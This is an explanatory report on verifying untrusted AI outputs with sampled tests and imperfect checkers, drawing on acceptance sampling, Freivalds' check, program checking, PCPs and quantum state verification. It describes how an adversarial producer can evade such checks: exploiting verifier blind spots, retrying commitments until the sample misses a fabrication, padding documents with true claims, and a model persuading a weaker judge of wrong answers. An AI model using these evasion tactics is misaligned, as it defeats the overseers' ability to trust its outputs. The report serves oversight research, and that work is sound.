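# Checking the outputs of untrusted AI systems with sampled tests and imperfect verifiers

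## What it means to check an untrusted system by sampling

Checking by sampling means judging a body of work from a limited number of randomly chosen tests. Manufacturers have long inspected goods this way. AI systems have made the problem more general, because they produce text, code and calculations far faster than anyone can read them, and because the people and programs that check this work also make mistakes.

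Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to questions about tax rules, and a reviewer has time to check 100. The reviewer picks 100 at random and runs each through a program that compares it with the tax code. The program is good, but it flags some correct answers and misses some wrong ones. The reviewer then has to decide whether to release all 1,000 answers to the public.

The model here is the *producer*, the untrusted system whose outputs need checking. Computer scientists who study interactive proofs, in which a weak party questions a powerful one before believing its claim, call this role the *prover*. The *verifier* accepts or rejects an output. Here it is the reviewer's program, but it can also be a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one), a second language model acting as judge, a person, or a measuring device.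 Each of the 100 checks is a *sampled test*, which the reviewer picks at random. The *verdict* is the decision to release the whole batch or send it back.

An untrusted producer is one that the reviewer does not assume to be competent or honest. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, gives a commercial example. A client hands data to a company, gets a trained model back, and wants to confirm that the model is accurate or safe by querying it, without repeating the training. The check has to take fewer resources than the training, or the client would have had no reason to hire the company.

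### What there is to sample

The tax reviewer checks a sample of the 1,000 answers to set an upper limit on how many in the whole batch are wrong, with a stated chance that the limit is too low. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem this way, testing whether a language model's failure rate is below a threshold that the user sets. A limit on the error rate is useful to an office that can tolerate a few wrong answers, but nearly useless to a taxpayer whose own answer nobody checked.

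A long report raises a different problem because its readers usually rely on it as a whole. The reviewer can break the report into separate claims and check a few at random, but if those pass, that is only weak evidence that the whole document is sound. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false. A reviewer who checks five claims will miss both false ones, and so pass the document, about three times in four, even without misjudging any claim.

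For some tasks the verifier can instead run random tests on a single output, designed so that an error anywhere in it is likely to show. The standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 check of matrix multiplication. A producer receives two square tables of numbers, A and B, and returns a third, C, as their product. The verifier draws a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and A by the result, then multiplies C by the same list and compares the two answers. If C is right, they always agree. If C has a single wrong entry, they disagree whenever the list has a one in the position that multiplies that entry, which happens half the time. Any other pattern of errors is caught at least half the time. A wrong product has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten rounds with fresh lists, so if C passes them all, the verifier can conclude that this one result is correct.

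The check also takes much less computation than recomputing the product. For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications, and one round of the check takes about three million. *Maverick* (2026), which concerns language models that run on someone else's hardware, describes a version that draws the numbers in the list from a larger range, so a single round misses an error even less often. But when the job is to multiply one table by one list, checking the result takes about as much effort as redoing the job.

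A random test is more likely to catch an error if it checks more of the output at once. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two overlapping sessions. If the schedule breaks one requirement, checking a single requirement at random finds the violation one time in a hundred. In their matrix example, C has 400 entries, but one round of Freivalds' check detects a single wrong entry half the time because the random list combines many entries in every comparison. No equivalent check is known for essays.

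### One test and the whole scheme

Two numbers describe a single test. The *true acceptance rate*, τ (tau), is the probability that one test accepts a correct output. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that one test accepts a wrong output. Suppose the tax program has τ = 0.95 and f = 0.10. The difference, 0.85, is the discrimination gap. At a gap of zero the program would accept right and wrong answers equally often and its results would carry no information, which is why Feng and colleagues exclude that case from their method. (They count a flagged failure as a "positive", so their true positive rate is 1 − f.)

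A checking scheme consists of the number of tests, how the reviewer draws them, and the rule that turns their results into a verdict. *Completeness* guarantees that the scheme as a whole accepts a good producer with at least a stated probability, and *soundness* guarantees that it accepts a bad producer with at most a stated probability.

Confusing the program's error rates on single answers with the scheme's error rates on whole batches leads to large mistakes. Suppose the reviewer releases a batch only if all 100 sampled answers pass. Even when all 1,000 answers are correct, the program rejects one in twenty on average, so the batch has only about a 0.6 percent chance of release. If the reviewer instead allows up to ten failures, a perfect batch passes about 99 percent of the time. A batch with 200 wrong answers passes less than once in 500 attempts, although the program accepts one wrong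 answer in ten.

The tolerant rule does worse at intermediate numbers of wrong answers. It releases a batch with 100 wrong answers nearly one time in five, and a batch with 50 wrong answers about two times in three. A claim of soundness therefore has to include the *error level*, ε (epsilon), which is the share of wrong outputs, or the distance from the target, that the scheme must detect. The *failure probability*, δ (delta), is the largest probability of a wrong verdict that the reviewer will accept. For ε = 0.20 and δ = 0.02, the tolerant rule is reliable enough at both releasing good batches and rejecting bad ones. For ε = 0.10 it is not, and the reviewer needs more tests or a better program.

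*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) illustrates ε and δ with the sale of a model. A seller asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80 percent accuracy on a validation set, and the buyer does not know whether a much better model was possible. Completeness means that if the seller is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer ends up with a model whose error is within ε of that of the best model in its class. Soundness means that whatever the seller does, with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer either rejects the offer or ends up with a model that good.

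When the checker is imperfect, requiring more checks to pass makes a wrong output less likely to be accepted but a correct one more likely to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues analyze this tradeoff for a person who carries out Freivalds' check on a matrix product and sometimes slips. On their assumptions, one check accepts a correct product with probability at least 0.98 and a wrong one with probability at most slightly over 0.50. If five checks must all pass, these bounds fall to 0.911 and 0.033. With limits of 5 percent on false acceptance and 10 percent on false rejection, and a fixed amount of effort to divide among the checks, five is the only number of checks for which their bounds guarantee both limits. They invented the figures for human reliability as an illustration.

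Completeness also assumes that the producer can answer the tests. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models true claims and asked them to convince a formal verifier, a program that follows a fixed protocol. Across three runs of 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 21 tasks per run. The researchers counted eight tasks that it failed despite having the right method. As Kolli and Anand point out, a rejection means only that the producer did not convince the verifier, so the claim may still be true.

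Soundness also does not determine the share of accepted producers that are good, because that share depends on how many bad ones apply. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) gives the example of a gate that AI models must clear before release. If 100 unacceptable candidates enter for every acceptable one, and 99 percent of the models that clear the gate must be acceptable, then an unacceptable candidate's chance of clearing it can be at most about one ten-thousandth of an acceptable candidate's.

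### Accidental errors and adversarial producers

The figures for the tax answers assume that the producer's errors are accidental and independent of each other. An *adversarial producer* may correlate its outputs and choose them to pass the tests. A model rewarded in training for passing a checker can end up behaving in much the same way, even without malice.

Random sampling removes part of the threat by keeping the producer from knowing which answers will be checked. If the reviewer always checked the first 100 answers, the producer could put its errors in the other 900. If the producer must hand over all 1,000 answers before the reviewer draws a random sample, the position of the errors doesn't affect the chance of catching them. Kolli and Anand illustrate this order of steps with a Rubik's cube. A prover claims that a scrambled cube has a solution of at most k moves and shows a position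 halfway through it. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for the moves of either the first half or the second. If no such solution exists, the prover can answer at most one of the two requests, so it fails at least half the time. This guarantee no longer holds if the prover can choose the halfway position after hearing the request.

But random sampling does not help catch errors that the verifier cannot detect. Suppose accidental errors fall equally into ten kinds, and the tax program has f = 0.10 because it always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. An adversarial producer would make only the tenth kind, so its f would be 1. A batch with 200 such errors would pass more often than a perfect batch, because the program accepts all 200 but wrongly flags one in twenty correct answers.

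Something similar happens without an adversary. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false acceptance rate as varying from case to case and approaching 1 where the producer and the verifier share a blind spot. The evidence for shared blind spots is fairly strong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, finds that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, fool at least six of eight model judges, so another judge will often repeat the mistake.

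A soundness guarantee against an adversarial producer needs a limit on false acceptance that holds for every wrong output and every strategy. An average from past tests cannot supply that limit. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the defender was also told that the verifier was smaller and that the defence should stay convincing, though the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues do not treat either rate as a bound, because they tried only two of the possible strategies. The limit of one half for Freivalds' check is proved algebraically, so it holds whatever strategy the producer uses.

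### One right answer or many

A *fixed target* is a single known correct output or state against which the verifier can compare every output. A matrix product is a fixed target because A and B determine exactly one correct C. This report draws on quantum physics because its theorems show how much a tester can establish about an untrusted source when the target is fixed. In these theorems, the source should emit one specified state repeatedly, and the experimenter can test it only with sampled, noisy measurements.

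Most tasks people give language models have more than one right answer. The *acceptable set* for a task is all the outputs that would count as correct. Two good summaries of the same research paper may not share a sentence, so a verifier that compared each with a reference summary would reject good work. A verifier that accepted anything on the right topic would let errors through.

A task can have many right answers and still be checkable. Many conference schedules may be free of conflicts, but a finite list of comparisons settles whether a particular schedule is one of them. No such list exists for a research summary. A reviewer can sample its claims and compare each with the paper, but a summary of a drug trial can consist entirely of true claims and leave out the side effects, and checking sampled claims will not reveal the omission. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to claims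 with a definite truth value, which excludes creative work and contested judgments. The lack of a clear standard also affects each single test, because somebody must decide which summaries are correct before anyone can estimate τ and f for them, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

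## What a passed sample proves when the checker makes no mistakes

Even if the reviewer's tax program were perfect, with τ = 1 and f = 0, a sample of 100 answers could lead to a wrong verdict, because the errors might all be among the 900 answers that nobody checked. The reviewer can calculate the probability of this, which depends heavily on whether the sample comes from a steady stream of outputs, a fixed batch, a single document or a single calculation.

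### The zero-failure rule

The simplest rule is to accept the producer only if every sampled output passes. If a share ε of its outputs is wrong and the tests are independent, one test passes with probability 1 − ε, two in a row pass with probability (1 − ε)^2, and N in a row pass with probability (1 − ε)^N. The reviewer wants that last number to be at most δ, which requires

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), or roughly ln(1/δ) / ε when ε is small.

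For ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the exact number of tests required is 299. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/N after N clean tests, at 95 percent confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests. Lowering δ tenfold, from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, raises the number only from 299 to 528 at ε = 1 percent. More tests are needed if the checker misses violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) puts the number for a 5 percent limit at about 120 if the checker misses half of them, compared with 59 for a perfect checker.

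A producer with an error rate of 1 percent or more would pass 299 tests without an error at most one time in twenty. The chance that a producer that passed has an error rate below 1 percent also depends on how common producers with rates that low were before testing, so it is not necessarily 95 percent, as people often assume.

A clean result is weaker evidence when errors are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.5 percent of prompts is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that does so for 1 percent. For rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, the ratio is only about 1.3, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two models apart.

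The rule also requires tests that are roughly independent and drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report results of zero or near zero, and finds that their counts are often not counts of such tests. One OpenAI figure covers repeated attempts at a single task. In a Gemini report, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Thirty failures at one task are weak evidence about a different task, so neither number of attempts can be used as N in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of tests is worse, because it could mean 0 out of 29 or 0 out of 2,995.

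Requiring zero failures can also reject good producers. A producer with an error rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than the limit, fails the 299-test rule about 26 percent of the time. If the reviewer runs 473 tests and allows one failure, the protection against a 1 percent error rate stays the same, but the good producer fails only about 8 percent of the time.

Industrial inspectors have long made this trade-off. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to limit how much defective material reached the consumer while keeping inspection costs low. They popularized the field now called acceptance sampling, and the Bell telephone system later used their tables, published as *Single Sampling and Double Inspection Tables* (1941). NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the example of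 bullets in the Second World War, where testing every bullet would have left none to ship and testing none risked failures in battle. The handbook stresses that the purpose is to decide whether a lot is acceptable, which takes less information than estimating its quality.

### A finite batch

The formula above treats the producer as an endless source of outputs. The tax reviewer has exactly 1,000 answers and never checks the same one twice. Suppose 10 of them are wrong and the reviewer checks 100. The first answer drawn is correct with probability 990/1,000. If it is, the second is correct with probability 989/999, and so on down to 891/901 for the hundredth. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing all ten errors:

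C(990, 100) / C(1,000, 100) ≈ 0.347,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The formula for an endless source gives 0.366, so drawing without replacement helps slightly. To bring the chance of a miss below 5 percent, the reviewer needs 258 checks instead of 299.

The size of the batch matters little if the share of errors stays the same. If 1 percent of a million answers are wrong, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. But if the reviewer cares about a fixed number of errors, the sample has to grow with the batch. With a single wrong answer among 1,000, the chance of finding it equals the share of answers checked, so a 95 percent chance takes 950 checks.

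### Why the outputs must come before the draw

If the producer hands over the whole batch before the reviewer draws the sample, it cannot change the outputs afterward. When the outputs are too large or too private for that, the producer can instead send a *commitment*, a short piece of data that fixes the outputs without revealing them. Commitments are usually made with a cryptographic hash, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The producer computes a fingerprint for each output, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and continues pairing until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. The producer sends the root, the reviewer draws the sample, and the producer reveals each sampled output along with the fingerprints needed to recompute the root, about ten per output for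 a batch of 1,000. If the producer has changed a sampled output since sending the root, the recomputed root will not match.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for running language models on machines that belong to different operators, uses this method. Every machine posts its root, and a hash of all the roots then determines the positions to check. The scheme works only if the producer cannot predict the sample when it commits and cannot later change what it has committed to.

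The second condition is easy to break by accident. Designers often derive the sample from the output itself, which avoids a live exchange. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) does this with the full visible text of a model's response, so the producer cannot choose the text after the draw. But a producer that can compute the sample in advance can keep trying until it gets a favorable one. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured this attack on their own system for checking language model computations. A cheating producer fabricates a value, commits to it, looks at which parts the resulting sample covers, and starts again if the sample would expose it. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds. In the tax example, with its 35 percent chance of a miss, a producer would need about three attempts on average. Even at δ = 5 percent, it would need about twenty, which would take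 a quarter of a second at GPT-2's speed.

Lim and Yong's remedy is to record exactly one commitment for each request and only then supply a fresh random number from outside. If the producer can register many commitments and pick one later, or start over under a new session name, it can still retry until it gets a favorable sample. The producer can also refuse to reveal an unfavorable sample, so the reviewer needs a policy for refusals.

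### One document with many claims

A document brings back the problem of a fixed number of errors, since two false claims can ruin a report whether it has 10 claims or 80. Bańka and Chudziak model a document with n claims, of which a reviewer checks b at random. A sound document has no false claims, and a flawed one has w. The flawed document passes if none of its false claims is in the sample, which happens with probability

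q = C(n − w, b) / C(n, b).

This is the same calculation as for the tax batch. Bańka and Chudziak then consider the position of a reader who knows only that the document passed. Let p be the share of documents that were sound before any checking. Sound documents always pass, because the checker makes no mistakes, so the share of passing documents that are sound is

p / (p + (1 − p) q).

The *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that a document that passes is sound. If q, the probability that a flawed document passes, is close to 1, the predictive value is barely higher than p, the proportion of all documents that are sound.

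True claims can therefore work as padding. If a producer adds 70 correct statements to a document with 10 claims, two of them false, a fixed number of checks is much less likely to hit the false ones. Bańka and Chudziak tested this with FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by text and tables. They assembled sets of claims to stand in for documents, 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed, and ran 20 random audits on each. With five checks and two false claims, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of flawed documents that passed from 0.220 to 0.880 and lowered the predictive value of a pass from 0.820 to 0.532. A reader who started with even odds would learn almost nothing from a pass on the longer document. The overall pass rate rose from 0.610 to 0.940, so anyone who watched only that number would have thought quality was improving.

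Length is mainly a danger when a document is almost entirely correct. When the number of errors grew with length, so that a fifth of all claims were false, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 over the same range.

A reviewer must increase the number of checks roughly in proportion to the document's length to keep the predictive value steady. If a document has n claims, w of them false, and the reader will tolerate a chance q₀ that it passes, the reviewer needs about (n/w) ln(1/q₀) checks. With even prior odds and two false claims, a predictive value of 0.8 takes 5 checks for a document of 10 claims and 40 for one of 80. A predictive value of 0.9 takes 7 and 53 checks respectively. The right target depends on the stakes. If publishing a flawed document does nine times as much harm as publishing a sound one does good, the reader should accept only at 0.9 or above, which means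 checking about two thirds of the 80-claim document.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The claims came from a benchmark, and its labels served as a perfect checker, so the results had to match the formula apart from random variation. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how errors are distributed in documents that language models actually write. In a real report, one false premise may make several later claims false, which would make a sample more likely to include an error. A single false claim may also matter more than all the others together. The formula also needs values for p and w, which a reviewer rarely knows.

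### Random questions about a single output

Freivalds' check avoids this problem for matrix multiplication because it tests every entry at once. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer returns a table C with 51 in place of 50.

The verifier draws the random list (0, 1). Multiplying B by the list gives (6, 8), and multiplying A by that gives (22, 50). Multiplying C by the same list gives (22, 51), so the verifier rejects C. If the verifier had drawn (1, 0), both calculations would have given (19, 43) and it would have missed the error. Only two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

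To prove this for tables of any size, let D be the difference between C and the true product. The verifier's two results agree exactly when D multiplied by the random list gives only zeros. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, which is multiplied by the 0 or 1 at one position in the list. For any fixed choice of the other positions, they contribute some total s to that row's result, so the result is s if this position holds 0 and s + d if it holds 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and at least half of all lists expose the error. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) reaches the same bound by treating the random zeros and ones as a selection of columns.

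If a table of a million entries contains a single error, five rounds have a nearly 97 percent chance of finding it, while a verifier that recomputed entries at random would have to recompute 950,000 of them for a 95 percent chance.

One random number can replace the whole list. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a version in which the verifier draws a number r and uses the list r, r², r³, ..., rⁿ, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Each row of the difference then becomes a polynomial in r of degree at most n. A nonzero polynomial of this kind has at most n roots, so a wrong product passes for at most n values of r. For n = 1,000 and a prime near 2^61, that is less than once in 10^15 attempts.

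The same fact about polynomials makes other calculations checkable. *Trustworthy Monte Carlo* (Harviainen, Kaski and Koivisto, 2022) describes a scheme for problems whose answer can be read off from a polynomial of degree D. The producer returns enough values to determine the whole polynomial. The verifier computes the true value at a random point and compares it with the value of the producer's polynomial there. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points, so a wrong one almost always fails if the verifier chooses from many more than D points. In favorable cases, the verifier's work is about the square root of the producer's. The scheme requires a single correct answer, so when a calculation uses random numbers, the verifier has to supply them. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments for later work.

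### Checking a program by asking it more questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a different approach, *program checking*, in 1989. The verifier checks whether a program's output on one input is correct, and it may run the same program on other inputs to do so. A correct program should always pass, and a program whose output on the original input is wrong should fail with high probability.

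Their best-known example concerns two networks, G and H, that may or may not be the same network with the points relabeled. Suppose the program claims they are different. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about which one the verifier picked, so the program's answer is wrong half the time. A wrong claim therefore has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds.

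Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld applied a similar idea in 1990 to functions with a simple algebraic pattern. A program g that takes a string of bits and returns one bit is *linear* if there is a fixed set of positions such that g returns 1 when the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 when it is even. If g is linear, then g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) for all strings x and y, where addition is bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. The linearity test draws x and y at random, runs g on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the equation holds.

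A linear program always passes. Mihir Bellare and colleagues later showed that if g differs from every linear function on at least a share ε of its inputs, each round fails with probability at least ε. By the zero-failure rule, 299 clean rounds, or 897 questions, are therefore enough for ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, even if g takes 100 bits and so has 2^100 possible inputs. The verifier doesn't need to know the correct answer to any question.

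Passing the test shows that g is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. g may also differ from that function on up to 1 percent of inputs, including one the verifier cares about. To find the linear function's value at a particular x, the verifier draws a random y and adds g(x + y) to g(y). Each of those two inputs is random when taken alone, so the sum is correct for that linear function with probability at least 98 percent, and repeating with new draws makes the result more reliable. To make this method fail at a chosen input, the producer would have to corrupt g on a large share of all inputs.

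These methods assume that the program's answer to each question does not depend on earlier questions. A producer that remembers the earlier questions could adjust its later answers to fit, which is another reason to make it commit before the questions begin.

### Proofs in which one error shows everywhere

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* extend this idea to written proofs. In an ordinary proof, a single wrong line can invalidate the conclusion, and someone who reads a few random lines will probably miss it. The producer therefore has to rewrite the proof in a form where any error shows up in many places.

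One way to do this is to replace a string of bits with a table that lists, for every possible set of positions, whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. For the string 101, the table has eight entries. Changing the last bit to get 100 changes four of them. However long the string is, changing any of its bits changes exactly half the table, so a few random lookups can tell the tables of two different strings apart.

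The verifier must also check that the table encodes a valid proof. It first runs the linearity test, which catches tables that are far from encoding any string. It then tests the equations that the bits of a valid proof must satisfy. As in Freivalds' check, it adds up a random selection of these equations and tests only the total, so a string that breaks even one equation fails half the time. A second table, for products of pairs of bits, lets the verifier handle equations that multiply bits.

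The table for a string of 100 bits would have 2^100 entries, so this version is useless in practice. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved the PCP theorem using polynomial-based encodings of manageable length. The theorem guarantees that any formal proof a computer can check can be rewritten so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of its bits, however long it is. The rewritten proof is at most polynomially longer than the original. A correct proof always passes, and any attempt to prove a false statement fails at least half the time. In interactive proofs, the verifier gets similar guarantees by questioning a more powerful prover instead of reading a written proof.

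### Why ordinary text and code are different

Nothing in a research report spreads an error beyond the sentence that contains it, so a producer can change a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 and leave every other sentence the same. Encoding the report would not help, because a false report can be encoded as correctly as a true one. The encoding in a checkable proof works only together with a complete list of formal conditions that a false proof must break, and nobody can write such a list for "this summary is accurate".

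Code is closer to mathematics, but most programs have no rule that relates their answer on one input to their answers on others. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return an item from a list of three, or a default value if the requested position doesn't exist. A faulty repair handles positions that are too high but not those that are too low. It passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but returns the last item for position −1. This function has only eight allowed inputs, so a checker can try them all. For a function with billions of inputs, random tests can only bound the share of inputs on which it fails. A program that fails on one input in a million passes 299 random tests 99.97 percent of the time, but an attacker may use one of the inputs on which it fails.

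The computation that produces a model's answer consists of arithmetic, so a producer could prove all of it. The main obstacle is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes around 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Checking random pieces of the computation takes less work, but it has the same weakness as checking random claims unless an encoding spreads the errors. Lim and Yong divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 into 163 pieces. They always proved the first and last and chose three of the other 161 at random, which gives a 1.9 percent chance of catching a single bad piece among those 161. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

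Sampling can work better than random choice when the checker knows where errors tend to appear. Anchuri and colleagues wanted to detect a company that secretly runs a different model from the one it promised. Checking one random unit of the network usually failed, because the differences appeared mostly in the late layers. They therefore start at a random output and follow a random path back to the input, checking every unit on the way. In their experiments, this always caught models that behaved very differently from the promised one. That result covers only the models and attacks they tried, whereas Freivalds' bound holds for every wrong product. Even a complete proof of the computation would show only that the promised model wrote the tax answer, which could still be wrong.

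## Quantum state verification: a fixed target, an untrusted source and noisy measurements

Freivalds' check and its relatives assume a verifier that never misreads a result. Physicists who test quantum devices cannot assume this, because every measuring instrument makes some errors. But unlike a reviewer of tax answers, they know exactly what the device should produce. In *quantum state verification*, a supplier claims that a source emits the same known quantum state every time, and an experimenter tests the claim with a limited number of random measurements. The source is the producer and the measuring apparatus is the verifier. The theory gives the number of tests needed for any error level ε and failure probability δ, and it covers noisy instruments and suppliers who cheat.

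### Random tests on pairs of photons

Suppose the source should emit pairs of photons in the *singlet state*. An experimenter can measure a photon's polarization in three standard settings, X, Y and Z, and each measurement gives plus or minus. The two photons of a singlet are *entangled*. Each result on its own is random, but if the experimenter measures both photons in the same setting, whether X, Y or Z, the results are always opposite.

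For each pair, the experimenter picks one of the three settings at random, measures both photons in it, and passes the pair if the results differ. A singlet always passes. A dishonest supplier might send ordinary pairs whose results are guaranteed to differ only in setting Z. In X and Y, their results are random and independent, so they differ half the time, and the pairs pass two-thirds of the tests on average. As with the tax sample, the supplier must not know the setting until the pair has left the source.

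The experimenter can test each pair only once, because measuring it destroys the state. They also do not try to work out the full state of the pairs, a procedure called tomography, because the number of measurements it needs grows exponentially with the number of particles.

### The spectral gap

A state's *fidelity* is the probability that it would pass an ideal test that always accepts the target and always rejects any state that can be perfectly distinguished from it. Its *infidelity*, ε, is one minus the fidelity and measures how far the state is from the target. The target has to be a pure state, meaning one that is not a random mixture of other states. If a mixture always passes a test, each state in it always passes too, so no test could single out the mixture.

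The ideal test of a singlet would require a joint operation on both photons, which is difficult when they are in different places. *Anonymous quantum sensing robust against state preparation errors* (2026) deals with this situation in a network whose participants have no quantum communication with each other and so can only measure their own particles. The random X, Y and Z tests need only separate measurements, but they are weaker than the ideal test.

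A short calculation shows how much weaker. Besides the singlet, a photon pair has three other basic states, and each of them passes in one of the three settings and fails in the other two. Whatever part of the state is not singlet therefore passes a random test with probability 1/3. A pair with infidelity ε passes with probability

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 1/3 = 1 − (2/3)ε.

The dishonest supplier's pairs have infidelity 1/2, so the formula gives two thirds, as before.

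The same argument works for any target. The verifier's tests, weighted by how often the verifier uses each one, combine into a single matrix, Ω. Since the target always passes, it is an eigenvector of Ω with eigenvalue 1, the largest possible. The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the highest pass probability of any state that has nothing in common with the target. The *spectral gap* is ν = 1 − λ₁, which is 2/3 for the singlet tests. A state whose infidelity is at least ε then passes one test with probability at most

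(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × λ₁ = 1 − νε.

If the copies are independent, the zero-failure rule applies with νε in place of ε:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − νε), or roughly ln(1/δ) / (νε).

Pallister, Linden and Montanaro (2018) introduced this method in *Optimal verification of entangled states with local measurements*. For ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, verifying the singlet takes 448 tests, compared with 299 for an ideal test. *Sample Complexity of Composite Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that the number of copies must grow in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε even when the experimenter can perform any measurement, so measuring the copies separately increases the number needed by only a constant factor.

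The number of particles affects N only through ν. Stabilizer states are a large family used in quantum computing and error correction. A standard set of random tests for them has a gap slightly above 1/2 at any size, so with perfect instruments, a state of 100 qubits (two-valued quantum units, such as the polarization of one photon) takes no more tests than a state of five. *Universal and Efficient Quantum State Verification via Schmidt Decomposition* (2025) gives a single protocol that works for every pure state of several particles. Its numerical calculations suggest that a constant number of tests is enough for states drawn at random.

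The original argument assumed that either every copy is perfect or every copy has infidelity of at least ε. *Efficient Verification of Pure Quantum States in the Adversarial Scenario* (Zhu and Hayashi, 2020) replaced this with the more natural condition that copies are independent and may have different infidelities. The probability that they all pass is then the product of their individual pass probabilities. For a given average infidelity, that product is largest when every copy has the same infidelity, so a run in which every copy passes limits the average infidelity of the tested copies. The limit applies to later copies only if the source keeps working as it did during the test.

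### Why noise changes 1/ε to 1/ε²

When the instrument sometimes misreads a photon, even a perfect copy can fail. Lan Zhang, Yinfei Li and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects verification in *Verification of entangled states under noisy measurements*. The target now passes a test with probability λ₀ < 1, and a state with infidelity ε passes with probability at most λ₀ − νε, where ν is now λ₀ − λ₁. In the terms used for the tax program, λ₀ is the true acceptance rate and νε is the discrimination gap. The verifier runs N tests and accepts the source if the share of passes reaches a threshold halfway between the two probabilities.

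Their example is a five-qubit stabilizer state with λ₀ = 0.9271, ν = 0.4341 and ε = 0.01. The target passes 92.71 percent of tests and the worst unacceptable state passes 92.28 percent. In a simulation with 20,000 tests, the target would pass 18,542 times on average and the unacceptable state 18,455 times. The difference is 87 passes, but each count has a standard deviation of about 37. A threshold halfway between the two averages gives the wrong verdict about 12 percent of the time.

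The share of passes has a standard deviation of about √(λ₀(1 − λ₀)/N), and the threshold is νε/2 away from each probability. To keep both errors near δ, this distance has to be at least z standard deviations, where z is about 2.33 for δ = 1 percent. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 4z² λ₀(1 − λ₀) / (νε)².

For the five-qubit state, this comes to roughly 80,000 tests. Lan Zhang and colleagues derive a more cautious formula from the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on random fluctuations, and it gives about 132,000. If the target always passed and the gap were the same, about 1,060 tests would be enough. The zero-failure rule doesn't work here, because even a perfect source would pass 1,060 noisy tests in a row only about once in 10^35 attempts.

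Halving ε doubles the number of tests needed with a perfect instrument and quadruples it with a noisy one. With a perfect instrument, a single failure proves that something is wrong, and a bad source produces one after about 1/(νε) tests. With the noisy instrument, the target fails 7.3 percent of the time and the bad state 7.7 percent, so a single failure doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The verifier has to measure both rates precisely enough to tell them apart, and random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

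The formula also shows that noise does little damage when the target's failure rate, 1 − λ₀, is no larger than νε. The variation then shrinks along with ε, and the number of tests again grows only as 1/ε. In the example, the failure rate would have to be below about 0.4 percent. Some earlier experiments reported growth close to 1/ε, but according to Lan Zhang and colleagues, those experiments' analyses controlled only one of the two errors, either accepting a bad state or rejecting a good one.

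### When noise hides the target

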